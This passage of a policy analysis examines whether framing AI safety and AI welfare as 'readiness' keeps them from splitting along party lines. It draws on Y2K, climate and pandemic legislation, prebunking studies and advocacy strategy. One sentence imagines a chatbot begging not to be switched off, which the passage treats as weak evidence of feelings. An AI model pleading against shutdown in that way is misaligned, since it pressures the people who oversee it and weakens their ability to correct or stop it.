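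In The Regulatory Review, Rost proposed a compromise that would let the sponsors keep their bans for now but require legislators to review them if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed. This would apply readiness framing to legislation, but none of the state laws or bills he examined contains such a requirement. He also warned that a ban can discourage research without forbidding it. In 1996, Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using its money to promote gun control, and funding for research on gun violence then fell by 96 percent.

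Rost presents the probabilities differently to different audiences. In his paper on the index, he describes experts' estimates for the next decade as comparable to those that justify spending on pandemic preparedness. In The Regulatory Review, he wrote that such estimates did not require precautionary governance. A skeptical legislator would probably find the second version easier to accept, but an opponent who read both could question the group's neutrality. An opponent could also cite the funding request, in which Rost compares the possible mistreatment of sentient AI to slavery and factory farming and mentions a separate sister organization that does advocacy.

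### Uncertainty as one side of the dispute

The philosopher William MacAskill and Lucius Caviola made a similar proposal in their July 2026 Guardian essay, *Could AI Be Conscious?*, urging people to ask what to do while the answer is uncertain. Caviola's paper *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* suggests why this might matter, because it raises the prospect of political polarization if the disagreement is "left unmanaged".

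Two months later, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman treated the essay as part of the other side's campaign, citing it in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) as an example of a "growing chorus" of people who argue that AI systems may deserve rights and protections.

Suleyman objects to the uncertainty itself. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document called a constitution, which repeats the company's uncertainty about their moral status. Suleyman argues that this in effect teaches Claude that it may be conscious and entitled to protection. He wants AI companies to treat the question as closed. Someone who holds that view can't accept "nobody knows, so let's prepare" without conceding the main point in dispute.

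Suleyman also thinks society must act early. He wants shared rules for how companies write training documents before those documents become part of systems everyone uses. He and Rost both say waiting would be a mistake, so an appeal to readiness can't settle their argument.

So far this is a dispute among executives, philosophers and a small nonprofit. It shows that an informed opponent may not see readiness framing as neutral, but not how ordinary Democrats and Republicans would react. Earlier attempts to prepare for uncertain dangers give some indication of how they might.

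### The Year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on January 1, 2000, they might have read "00" as 1900. Companies had to repair their own systems and find out whether their suppliers had repaired theirs. Many wouldn't share what they knew, because they feared being sued over an inaccurate statement.

Congress responded in 1998 with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act. According to FindLaw's *How Safe Is The Y2K Harbor For The Good Samaritan?*, it protected companies that made inaccurate statements about the problem unless they knew the statements were false, were reckless or meant to deceive. The law also gave companies a temporary antitrust exemption so they could work on repairs together. AI companies have asked for similar help to slow down together.

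Even this modest law began as two competing bills. A Republican congressman introduced the Clinton administration's version, which trial lawyers supported. A Republican and a Democrat from California introduced the other, which 55 industry groups supported. The Senate passed a compromise by unanimous consent, which any one senator could have blocked, and the House passed it by voice vote. In *Statement on Senate Action on Year 2000 Information and Readiness Legislation*, Clinton (1998) called the bill bipartisan and said it would help the country prepare.

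The 1998 law left open how much companies would have to pay if their computers failed. A year later, House Republicans introduced a bill to limit those payments, the Year 2000 Readiness and Responsibility Act. Its title also included "readiness", but this time the parties split.

| Vote | Result | What is known about the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law, 1998 | Unanimous consent in the Senate, voice vote in the House | No individual votes recorded |
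| House liability bill, May 1999 | 236–190 | Republicans 208–9 in favor, Democrats 180–28 against |
| Senate liability bill, June 1999 | 62–37 | 33 Democrats and 4 Republicans against |
| Compromise in the Senate, July 1999 | 81–18 | At most 18 Democrats against |
| Compromise in the House, July 1999 | 404–24 | At most 24 Democrats against |

In the House, 96 percent of Republicans and 13 percent of Democrats voted for the bill, a partisan gap of 82 points, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 128*. *Y2K Immunity Passed*, a bulletin from ATLA, the national association of trial lawyers, reported how the Senate split and that the Clinton administration had threatened to veto both bills.

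The parties were fighting over money. In a June 1999 debate, a supporter of the Senate bill listed banks, insurers, utilities and retailers on one side and trial lawyers on the other (Congressional Record, 1999). The supporter also said that more than 500 law firms had set up practices to handle Year 2000 lawsuits. Businesses and trial lawyers had been fighting for years over limits on lawsuits, with Republicans mostly supporting the businesses and Democrats the lawyers.

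The White House and congressional negotiators reached a compromise on June 29. It capped punitive damages, but only for firms with fewer than 50 employees and not in cases of fraud, according to The Gray Sheet's *Y2K liability legislation*. The final law also excluded claims for injury or death, and protected homeowners from foreclosure if a computer failure kept a lender from processing their payments, according to Voteview's *106th Congress > Senate > Vote 196* (1999). In the House debate on the *Conference Report on H.R. 775* (1999), one member who had been unable to support the original bill called the new one "a marked improvement" and credited Democrats and the administration. Both houses passed the new bill by large majorities two days after the deal.

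Sponsors had called both bills readiness measures, so the framing can't explain why only one divided the parties. Limits on what injured customers could collect explain it much better, since the parties divided when a bill imposed those limits and came back together when negotiators reduced them. Low public attention explains the 1998 vote better than the 1999 compromise, because attention to the problem was growing as the date approached.

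The deadline probably helped too. A law passed after January 1, 2000, would have come too late to serve much of its purpose, so both sides had a reason to settle. Nobody can give a similar date for when AI systems will become sentient or escape control. The Year 2000 problem was also easier to accept as real, since any programmer could find the two-digit years in the code, although people disagreed about how bad the failures would be.

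### Rising seas

Climate change tests the argument more directly, because the parties disagree about the danger itself. A town can raise a road without deciding why the sea is rising, so planning for floods should divide people less than cutting emissions.

Votes in Congress give this some support. In 2021, 19 of the Senate's 50 Republicans voted for an infrastructure law that included about $50 billion for protection against floods, fires and other disasters. A year later, no Republican in either house voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, which contained the largest federal program ever for cutting emissions. But most of the infrastructure money was for projects such as roads, bridges and railways, and only 13 House Republicans supported that law. The Inflation Reduction Act also raised taxes and regulated drug prices. So the two votes can't show how much of the difference in Republican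 support came from preparing for climate change instead of trying to limit it.

Polls are also hard to compare, because a question about a sea wall usually describes a local benefit, while a question about emissions describes a national cost. To find out whether preparation itself narrows the partisan gap, a pollster would have to ask the same people about both policies and state the same price for each.

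State laws show the effect of cost more clearly. In 2021 Florida's Republican-led legislature passed a flood-protection grant program with almost no opposition, and Governor Ron DeSantis signed it. Communities that want the grants have to plan with federal projections of sea-level rise. Yet in 2024 DeSantis signed a law that deleted most mentions of climate change from the state's energy policy. Agreeing on flood protection did not make Florida's politicians any less divided about emissions.

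North Carolina's politicians fought over preparing for sea-level rise. In 2010 a panel of scientists advised the state to plan for a rise of about one meter by 2100. Developers and officials from coastal counties objected, partly because the state could have used the figure to restrict building. In 2012 the Republican-led legislature barred state agencies until 2016 from setting rates of sea-level rise for use in regulation. Governor Bev Perdue, a Democrat, let the bill become law without signing it.

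Both states had Republican legislatures, long, low coastlines and official projections, so the laws didn't differ because one state had avoided arguing about the science. In Florida, a community that used the projections could get money, while in North Carolina, a landowner might have lost the right to build. These financial consequences explain the contrast better than framing does, although the comparison isn't clean because nine years and several destructive hurricanes separated the two laws.

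North Carolina also shows that a readiness plan sometimes has to estimate how likely or how large a danger is. A wall that stops a meter of water costs more than one that stops half a meter, so engineers need to estimate how high the water will rise. Similarly, an advisory committee on AI sentience can meet without deciding how likely sentience is, but a law that protects only some models needs a threshold.

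Experiments also suggest that people judge a danger partly by what they would have to do about it. In a small 2014 study by the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, 55 percent of Republicans who read about free-market remedies for climate change agreed that temperatures would rise as scientists predicted, compared with 22 percent of those who read about government regulation. A year later, Dan Kahan and colleagues published an experiment with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England. Participants who read about geoengineering as a response to climate change were less divided about the scientific evidence than those who read about stricter limits on emissions.

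Neither study tested a message about sea walls or resilience, and neither followed participants for long. Both also changed the proposed remedy, which is more than a change of wording. A campaign for AI safety could do the same by proposing something conservatives find acceptable, such as insurance requirements instead of a new federal agency. If that narrowed the partisan gap, it would be mainly because of the policy, not the framing.

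A readiness label doesn't reliably protect an existing program. President Trump signed the 2018 law that authorized Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities, a federal grant program. In 2025 his administration canceled it, saying the program had been more concerned with political agendas than with helping disaster victims. Republicans in Congress were among those who asked for it to be restored, probably because it had been paying for projects in their districts.

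Meanwhile, the partisan gap among voters on whether global warming had begun widened by another 13 points between 2010 and 2026, when Florida and Congress passed most of these measures. The gap might have grown faster without them, but nothing in the record shows that it would have.

### Pandemic laws before Covid-19

Laws on pandemics and biological attacks have had more support from both parties than most readiness measures. In 2004 the Senate voted 99–0 and the House 414–2 to create Project BioShield, which buys drugs and vaccines against biological weapons. A 2006 law set up a federal agency to develop treatments for future emergencies, and Congress renewed that law in 2013 and 2019. Trump signed the 2019 renewal about six months before the first known cases of Covid-19.

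In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how prepared they were for epidemics, ranked the United States first. Less than six months later, Democrats and Republicans were dividing over the pandemic. This is another reason not to read the Sentience Readiness Index as a forecast of how calmly a country would react if an AI system appeared to be suffering.

The pandemic laws paid for stockpiles, research and planning. They took up a small part of the federal budget, and most voters had probably never heard of them. In 2020 the parties divided over when a governor should close restaurants, whether children should wear masks in school and who should compensate people for lost work. The earlier laws hadn't settled those questions. Their low cost and the lack of public attention are enough to explain why Congress had agreed on them, whatever its members called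 the bills.

Readiness framing also works only for a limited time, because people can't put off deciding whether a threat is real once it arrives. In 2019 a senator could vote to prepare for a pandemic without an opinion on how dangerous the next one would be, but by March 2020 the senator had to say whether COVID-19 was dangerous enough to close a city.

Democrats and Republicans then argued about past preparation too. Democrats accused Trump of dissolving the White House's pandemic office in 2018, and his officials replied that they had merged its work into another team. Preparation did help to produce the Covid-19 vaccines quickly. The agency Congress created in 2006 helped pay for them under a program that Trump started, but Republicans were still much less likely than Democrats to get vaccinated.

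A defender of readiness framing could reply that Congress prepared for the wrong part of the problem. People might have had less to fight over if a law had settled in advance who could close businesses, on what evidence and for how long. A similar law for AI could specify which official may order a company to shut down a dangerous model, what evidence that official would need, and who would judge a claim that a model was suffering. But such a law would be much harder to pass than one creating a stockpile, because companies and voters could see how it might hurt them.

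### Warnings before the fight

The Harder Problem Project's other main idea is prebunking, which means giving people accurate information or a warning before they encounter misleading claims. In its funding request, the project says researchers have shown this to be "far more effective" than correcting the claims afterward.

In 2015, the political scientists Toby Bolsen and James Druckman published survey experiments that tested this sequence on nationally representative samples. They studied how people respond to a technology when someone has politicized the science behind it, for example by suggesting that politics has made the research impossible to trust. Some people received a warning before the politicizing message and others received a correction after it, so the researchers could compare the two remedies with each other and with no remedy.

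Politicization weakened the effect of information that scientists agreed on, and warnings and corrections both helped to restore it. Warnings worked better than corrections, according to slides from a Society for Risk Analysis webinar (SRA, 2018), but corrections could be especially effective when people were motivated to form an accurate opinion. The findings were largely the same across technologies and groups of participants. This supports the Harder Problem Project's preference for acting early, but "far more effective" is too strong, because the advantage of a warning depended partly on the audience's motives.

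The result may not carry over well to AI sentience. Bolsen and Druckman's warnings protected information that scientists already agreed on, but experts on consciousness disagree, and an honest warning would have to say so. In these experiments, politicization had its effect by making people unsure whether they could trust the science. An educator on AI sentience starts by telling people that the science is unsettled, which listeners could easily take as permission to believe whatever their own side believes.

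Prebunking might still work on narrower claims. Researchers who assess AI consciousness often distrust behavior as evidence, because a model can imitate human behavior without having the feelings behind it. A reporter could explain this before another chatbot begs not to be switched off, so readers would know the plea is weak evidence of feelings. On AI safety, an educator could explain in advance what a safety test involves, before anyone calls it a government takeover or a guarantee that a model is harmless.

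Who delivers the message could also matter. In an experiment on climate misinformation, corrections persuaded people most when they came from Republicans speaking against their party's apparent interest, and the effect varied with the listener's party. AI welfare has no obvious equivalent yet, because neither party has taken a clear position for anyone to speak against.

Bolsen and Druckman's results also concern trust in scientific information and support for technologies, not the partisan gap. A study would be evidence that prebunking slows polarization only if it showed that the gap grew less among people who had received the warning than among people who hadn't.

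### An experiment that would settle it

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether readiness framing slows polarization over AI. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to design but expensive to run.

Researchers could ask Democrats and Republicans about a permanent committee to advise the state on AI sentience, modeled on the British committee for animals. Half the participants would read that AI systems will soon be able to suffer, so the state needs the committee. The other half would read that nobody knows whether AI systems will ever be able to suffer, but that the state should be ready. Some people in each half would also read that the parties' leaders had taken opposite sides. Because it isn't clear which party would favor the committee, the researchers should randomly vary which party's leaders are described as supporting it.

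The table shows two possible results, with invented partisan gaps in support for the committee.

| Description of the committee | Gap with no party positions | Gap after leaders disagree, if readiness framing doesn't protect | Gap after leaders disagree, if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will soon be able to suffer | 10 points | 30 points | 30 points |
| Nobody knows, but be ready | 5 points | 25 points | 10 points |

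If readiness framing doesn't protect opinion from party cues, disagreement between party leaders widens the gap between their voters by 20 points under either description. The gap would still be smaller under readiness framing, but only because it started smaller. If the framing does protect opinion, the leaders' disagreement adds only 5 points among people who read the readiness version. Only this result would support the claim that readiness framing slows polarization.

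Telling the two results apart would take far more than the 4,000 people needed to compare a message's effects on the two parties, because researchers would also need to measure whether the difference between those effects changes when leaders disagree. Measuring that change to within about 6 points would require about 16,000 people, or fewer if researchers asked everyone's opinion both before and after the text.

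A second experiment should vary the burden the proposal imposes. Some people would consider a committee that only gives advice, and others a committee that could make a company suspend a model for six months during an investigation. If readiness framing narrowed the partisan gap for the first committee but not for the second, the low burden would explain most of the effect, as it seems to have done in 1998 and in Florida.

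The researchers would have to interview the same people again several months later to see whether the effect had lasted. Salience is harder to study in a survey because the questions themselves draw people's attention to the issue. If Kentucky's legislature takes up the proposed ban on AI personhood, researchers could study salience by questioning voters there before and after the debate and comparing them with voters in a neighboring state that has no such bill.

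## Whether AI should be kept out of party politics

If framing can't reliably keep voters from dividing by party, supporters of AI safety have to decide how much they would give up to avoid a party fight. They could accept a mild law that both parties will vote for, or hold out for a strict one and hope one party becomes strong enough to pass it alone.

### Why a party fight could be costly

A party can seldom pass much in Congress by itself. Curry and Lee, in *Non-Party Government*, tracked 254 policies that majority parties prioritized between 1985 and 2016. The majority got most of what it wanted on 20 percent of them and nothing on 49 percent. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD-Led Study Finds Congressional Lawmaking Remains Largely Bipartisan* (2019), the majority succeeded without support from the minority party on only 10 of the 254, or 4 percent.

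Party control explained little of the overall variation in how much Congress passed, the political scientist Benjamin Schneer said in an interview for Niskanen Center's *Are Divided Governments the Cause of Delays and Shutdowns?* (2019). He estimated that divided government, in which different parties control Congress and the presidency, has reduced the number of significant laws by about four per two-year Congress since 1900. Even a party that controls both usually needs some of its opponents' votes, because ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the Senate's 100 members. A party that holds Congress but not the presidency also faces the president's veto.

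A law that one party passes alone may also not last. The political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead studied major repeals from 1877 to 2012. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), they found that repeal became more likely as voters removed the coalition that had passed a law. One election can remove a coalition from a single party, but rarely one from both.

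Still, most laws survive. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* explains that repeals are less likely to pass than any other kind of bill, partly because people who benefit from a law fight to keep it. Repeal is most likely in a law's first ten years, and when a united majority has just regained power after a long time without it. Republicans campaigned against President Obama's health care law for years, but when they controlled Congress and the presidency in 2017, they managed only to cut its penalty for being uninsured to zero.

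Losing one party's voters may be harder to reverse than losing a law, because a later Congress can pass a repealed law again but can't make voters trust evidence about AI safety. As the parties divided over climate change, Republicans became less likely to blame human activity for it. If Republicans came to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, many might dismiss a failed safety test because of who reported it.

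### What a party can offer

A party that owns an issue has reason to spend time and money on it. Ragusa notes that all of a party's candidates benefit from its reputation on an issue, so the party defends its laws on that issue even when they are flawed. Neither party defends AI safety this way yet. Hawley and Blumenthal can introduce a testing bill together, but neither party's leaders lose much if it dies in committee.

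Parties can also agree easily because a law requires little. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an opinion post on a forum, mentions a stalled bill in London, a slimmed-down act in Brussels and shelved disclosure rules in Washington. It attributes these outcomes to industry having organized at every stage when the public had not. Three examples can't rule out other explanations, such as officials' fear of falling behind other countries.

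Partisan conflict sometimes produces bigger laws. Penn State's *Political polarization may slow legislation make higher stakes laws likelier* describes a study of 1948 to 2020, which found that Congress passed fewer laws as the parties moved apart, but the laws it passed were larger and changed policy more. Someone who thinks only strict rules would prevent a disaster could take this as a reason to wait for a favorable majority. But Congress also packs more unrelated measures into each bill than it once did, and a longer bill isn't necessarily stricter.

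Finally, advocates may be unable to keep AI out of party politics. If AI put millions of people out of work, candidates would argue about it regardless of what a few nonprofits had recommended, and AI safety could be drawn into the argument.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

A party can pass a law alone and later lose much of it. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, a climate law, passed without a single Republican vote. Three years later, Republicans cut it back in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill from which the Senate had just removed the ban on state AI laws. That bill passed the Senate 51 to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, and the House 218 to 214, according to Ballotpedia's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. If two House supporters had switched sides, it would have failed on a tie.

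The table's estimates come from the Congressional Research Service's two-part summary, *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). Some estimates run through 2033 and others through 2034, so they can't be added into a single total.

| What the tax credits support | What Congress did in 2025 | Projected effect on the federal budget |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles (three credits) | Ended them after September 2025 | Saves $190 billion |
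| New clean power plants (two credits) | Set early deadlines for wind and solar, kept the credits longer for other sources | Saves $152 billion |
| Solar panels and other clean energy at home | Ended the credit after 2025 | Saves $77 billion |
| Manufacturing of clean energy parts | Cut the credit's cost by about half | Saves $49 billion |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept the credit, with limits on foreign ties | None |
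| Carbon capture | Kept the credit and raised some payments | Costs $11 billion |
| Clean fuels, including biodiesel | Extended the main credit by two years | Costs $26 billion |

Republicans had voted against every part of the 2022 law, so their original opposition can't explain why some parts survived. A better explanation is who received the benefits. Nuclear power, carbon capture and farm-based fuels have many Republican supporters, while electric cars and solar panels had become symbols of Democratic climate policy. But benefits in Republican districts were not always enough to save a credit. Ragusa reports that 18 House Republicans had asked their leaders not to repeal the energy credits prematurely. Ragusa correctly predicted that Congress would not repeal the whole law, but wrongly expected any repeals to be fairly minor.

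The CHIPS and Science Act, another law from the summer of 2022, allows a rough comparison. It subsidizes American chip factories and passed with the votes of 17 Republican senators. Trump called it a "disaster" during the 2024 campaign, yet the 2025 law raised its tax credit for those factories from 25 to 35 percent. Support from both parties may have protected it, but rivalry with China also gave Republicans a reason to keep subsidizing chips, regardless of who had voted for the law.

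A party-line AI safety law would probably be harder to pass than the climate law was, and harder to repeal. Democrats passed the climate law, and Republicans cut it, through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate act with a simple majority but only on taxes and spending. A law that required safety tests would be mainly regulation, so passing or repealing it would probably take 60 votes. An executive order doesn't have this protection, which is why Trump could revoke Biden's in a day.

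### Climate laws in the states

Renae Marshall and Matthew Burgess studied 418 climate bills that state legislatures enacted between 2015 and 2020 and 450 that failed. *For climate change mitigation, bipartisan politics can work* (2022), a University of Colorado release, reports that about a third of all the bills had sponsors from both parties. Republican-controlled legislatures passed a third of the enacted bills. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Common Ground*, bills with at least one Republican sponsor tended to pass overwhelmingly, while bills with only Democratic sponsors often passed more narrowly.

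Bills with Republican sponsors also mostly offered money or more choice. A 2015 Georgia law, for example, let homes and businesses lease solar panels. Bills with only Democratic sponsors more often restricted choice, for example by limiting emissions. *Advancing Bipartisan Decarbonization Policies* (Marshall, 2021), an earlier thesis on a smaller sample, found the same contrast within renewable energy, where the voluntary goals that passed had sponsors from both parties and the mandatory ones had only Democratic sponsors.

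This study offers some support to each side of the argument, because it shows that lawmakers can cooperate on an issue that has already divided voters, but that they often do so by leaving out requirements. It didn't measure how much each law cut emissions or how long it lasted, and Burgess cautioned that the results concern what can pass, not which strategy an activist should choose. AI may also differ from climate because most Republican voters tell pollsters they want mandatory safety tests, so an AI bill that both parties could support might still be able to include requirements.

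In 2021, North Carolina's Republican legislature and Democratic governor enacted a bipartisan law requiring a 70 percent cut in power-plant emissions by 2030, as Scientific American's *State Climate Action Raced Forward in 2021* reported. In July 2025 the legislature canceled that target over another Democratic governor's veto, according to e-mc2.gr's *One Key State Remains in Limbo on Climate and Clean Energy Policies*. The same article describes New York climate advocates who feel that Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, is willing to undermine the state's earlier climate laws. Once energy bills rose, neither bipartisan agreement nor control by a sympathetic party guaranteed that a policy would last.

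One-party control helps states act. Latitude Media's *Mapping the state level battles over blocking renewable energy* reports that legislators introduced more than 300 bills in 2025 about where companies may build renewable energy projects. Only 39 passed, all in states where one party held both chambers and the governor's office. About a quarter of states had divided control, so they would have passed nine or ten of the 39 if divided control made no difference. But some of the 39 made building harder. An advocate who prefers party control to compromise has to accept that the other party will also pass the laws it wants in the states it controls.

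Suppose, for illustration, that a strict federal AI law has a 20 percent chance of passing on party lines and then a 50 percent chance of surviving the next change of government. A mild law that requires company safety plans and audits has a 60 percent chance of passing and a 90 percent chance of surviving. The strict law then has a 10 percent chance of both passing and surviving, and the mild law has a 54 percent chance. The mild law would prevent more harm on average unless the strict law, if it lasted, would prevent more than five times as much. Someone who thinks safety plans and audits are nearly useless against a superintelligent system may believe it would, so part of the disagreement over strategy is about how dangerous AI is.

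### Advice to AI safety advocates

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an opinion essay on an internet forum, recommends that AI safety organizations take no position on other issues and that their public figures keep quiet about subjects like housing or the Middle East. It argues that if an astronomer warning of an approaching asteroid also posted constantly about zoning, people would start to doubt that the asteroid was coming. The essay accepts that AI safety is itself political, since it involves regulation and treaties.

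The essay attributes the climate divide partly to activists who took up every other left-wing cause, but gives no evidence that this mattered much. The climate research suggests that the proposed remedies and cues from party leaders mattered more. One commenter objected that many people in AI safety see these causes as connected. Another thought the comparison with climate was too simple, noting that supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, are about evenly split on climate action. That commenter suggested that AI safety might instead divide nationalists from internationalists. Still, an advocate loses very little by staying silent on zoning, so the advice may be worth following even if its benefit is small.

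**Recruiting champions in both parties.** The same essay calls agreement between the parties an unstable equilibrium that opponents will try to upset, and recommends recruiting prominent supporters on the left and the right to maintain it. According to Marshall's thesis, fossil fuel interests began in about 2010 to punish Republicans who supported climate policy as a warning to others, and helped to defeat some of them in primaries. Leading the Future used the same method against Alex Bores, a Democrat. Champions may therefore need campaign money as well as good arguments, and Public First's support includes such money.

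Courting both parties can also look insincere. Leicht warns, in an essay summary on the page of his newsletter *Threading the Needle*, that obvious political opportunism can hurt AI policy with both.

The policy analyst Anton Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, argues that once part of AI policy becomes a major public issue, its fate depends more on the economy and the national mood than on its merits. Leicht would keep policies that need precision, such as safety rules for the most advanced models, out of public view while experts and companies work out a compromise. Other policies, such as large payments to people who lose their jobs, need public pressure, which Leicht thinks is also good at blocking proposals. The coalition that defeated the proposed ban on state AI laws included Nashville artists and people who fear AI will cause human extinction, and its members didn't have to agree on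 an alternative.

Leicht's main cautionary example is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. He thinks safety advocates helped interest them in AI, and that the resulting bill is so badly designed that its supporters now defend it only as a way to send a message.

Leicht answers two objections. The first is that his advice is undemocratic. He replies that elected officials may try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the result. The second is that companies won't compromise unless the public forces them to. He replies that they should fear the harsher rules an angry public would demand later. But that threat works only if someone is prepared to stir up the anger, so the quiet negotiators depend on the campaigners Leicht wants to restrain. His advice may also have come too late for some subjects, since Democrats have already campaigned against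 the industry.

Trippenbach and colleagues instead recommend making AI a bigger issue. They want campaigns about everyday harms to create "policy demand", so that politicians feel pressure to regulate it. Using surveys from five countries, they identify two groups as especially likely to take part, which they call Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* casts doubt on both their hope and Leicht's fear. The study tested competing political messages about AI's economic effects in several countries. The messages changed people's policy views as intended, but made them less willing to take political action and less supportive of extreme petitions. If this holds more widely, more campaigning might mobilize and divide voters less than expected. But the messages were about jobs and automation, and weaker support for extreme petitions doesn't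 show that the partisan gap narrowed.

One commenter on the forum essay thinks AI safety should accept partisan conflict and try to win it by joining the left, which already distrusts AI companies. The commenter believes that avoiding the left led people who cared about safety to join those companies instead of opposing them. The essay's author replied that much of the left considers AI a scam, which is hard to reconcile with fearing its power. The author added that Republicans such as Hawley, Blackburn and DeSantis are open to persuasion.

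The best evidence for fighting over AI through party politics comes from state climate policy. Trachtman, Inal and Meckling studied Colorado, Illinois and New York after Democrats won full control of all three in 2018, in *Building Winning Climate Coalitions*. They argue that strong climate laws depend on mobilizing supporters and splitting the fossil fuel industry. The AI industry is already split, since Anthropic has funded one side and OpenAI's president backs the other. But the study covers only states where Democrats had just won, so it doesn't show how the strategy works where they lose. An AI company that disliked one state's rules could also still appeal to Congress.

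### Advice for AI welfare

All of this advice concerns AI safety, which majorities in both parties already support. Advocates who avoid a fight over safety tests protect that support. AI welfare has little support to protect, since only a minority of Americans favor legal rights even for sentient AI, and few legislators have opposed the bans on AI personhood.

When few people are paying attention, the side that acts first has an advantage. The sponsors of the bans on AI personhood acted first, so Leicht's advice to settle policy early suits them better than their opponents. Welfare advocates could still use the time while attention is low to ask for small things, such as research money or an expiry date on a ban, that don't require most voters to care about machines.

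The single-cause rule could also separate the AI safety and AI welfare movements. A safety organization that followed it strictly would say nothing about AI welfare unless it thought the treatment of AI systems affected the risk of losing control of them. Salib and Goldstein's argument about property rights is one reason to think so, and Suleyman's warning about training is a reason to oppose some welfare measures.

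Agreement between the parties can be an obstacle to change, as it was for same-sex marriage. In 1996, when Gallup found 27 percent support for it, majorities of both parties in Congress voted to deny it federal recognition. Keeping the issue out of party politics then would have meant leaving that law in place. Democratic leaders later took up the cause, and the parties fought over it for years. By 2022 support had reached 71 percent, and 12 Republican senators voted to protect such marriages in federal law.

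AI welfare advocates can take only limited encouragement from the comparison. Many voters changed their minds after learning that a friend or relative was gay, and nobody doubted that these people had feelings. Whether AI has feelings is the main point in dispute. A party that took up AI welfare today would be defending an unpopular position on behalf of beings that can't vote and may not be able to suffer.
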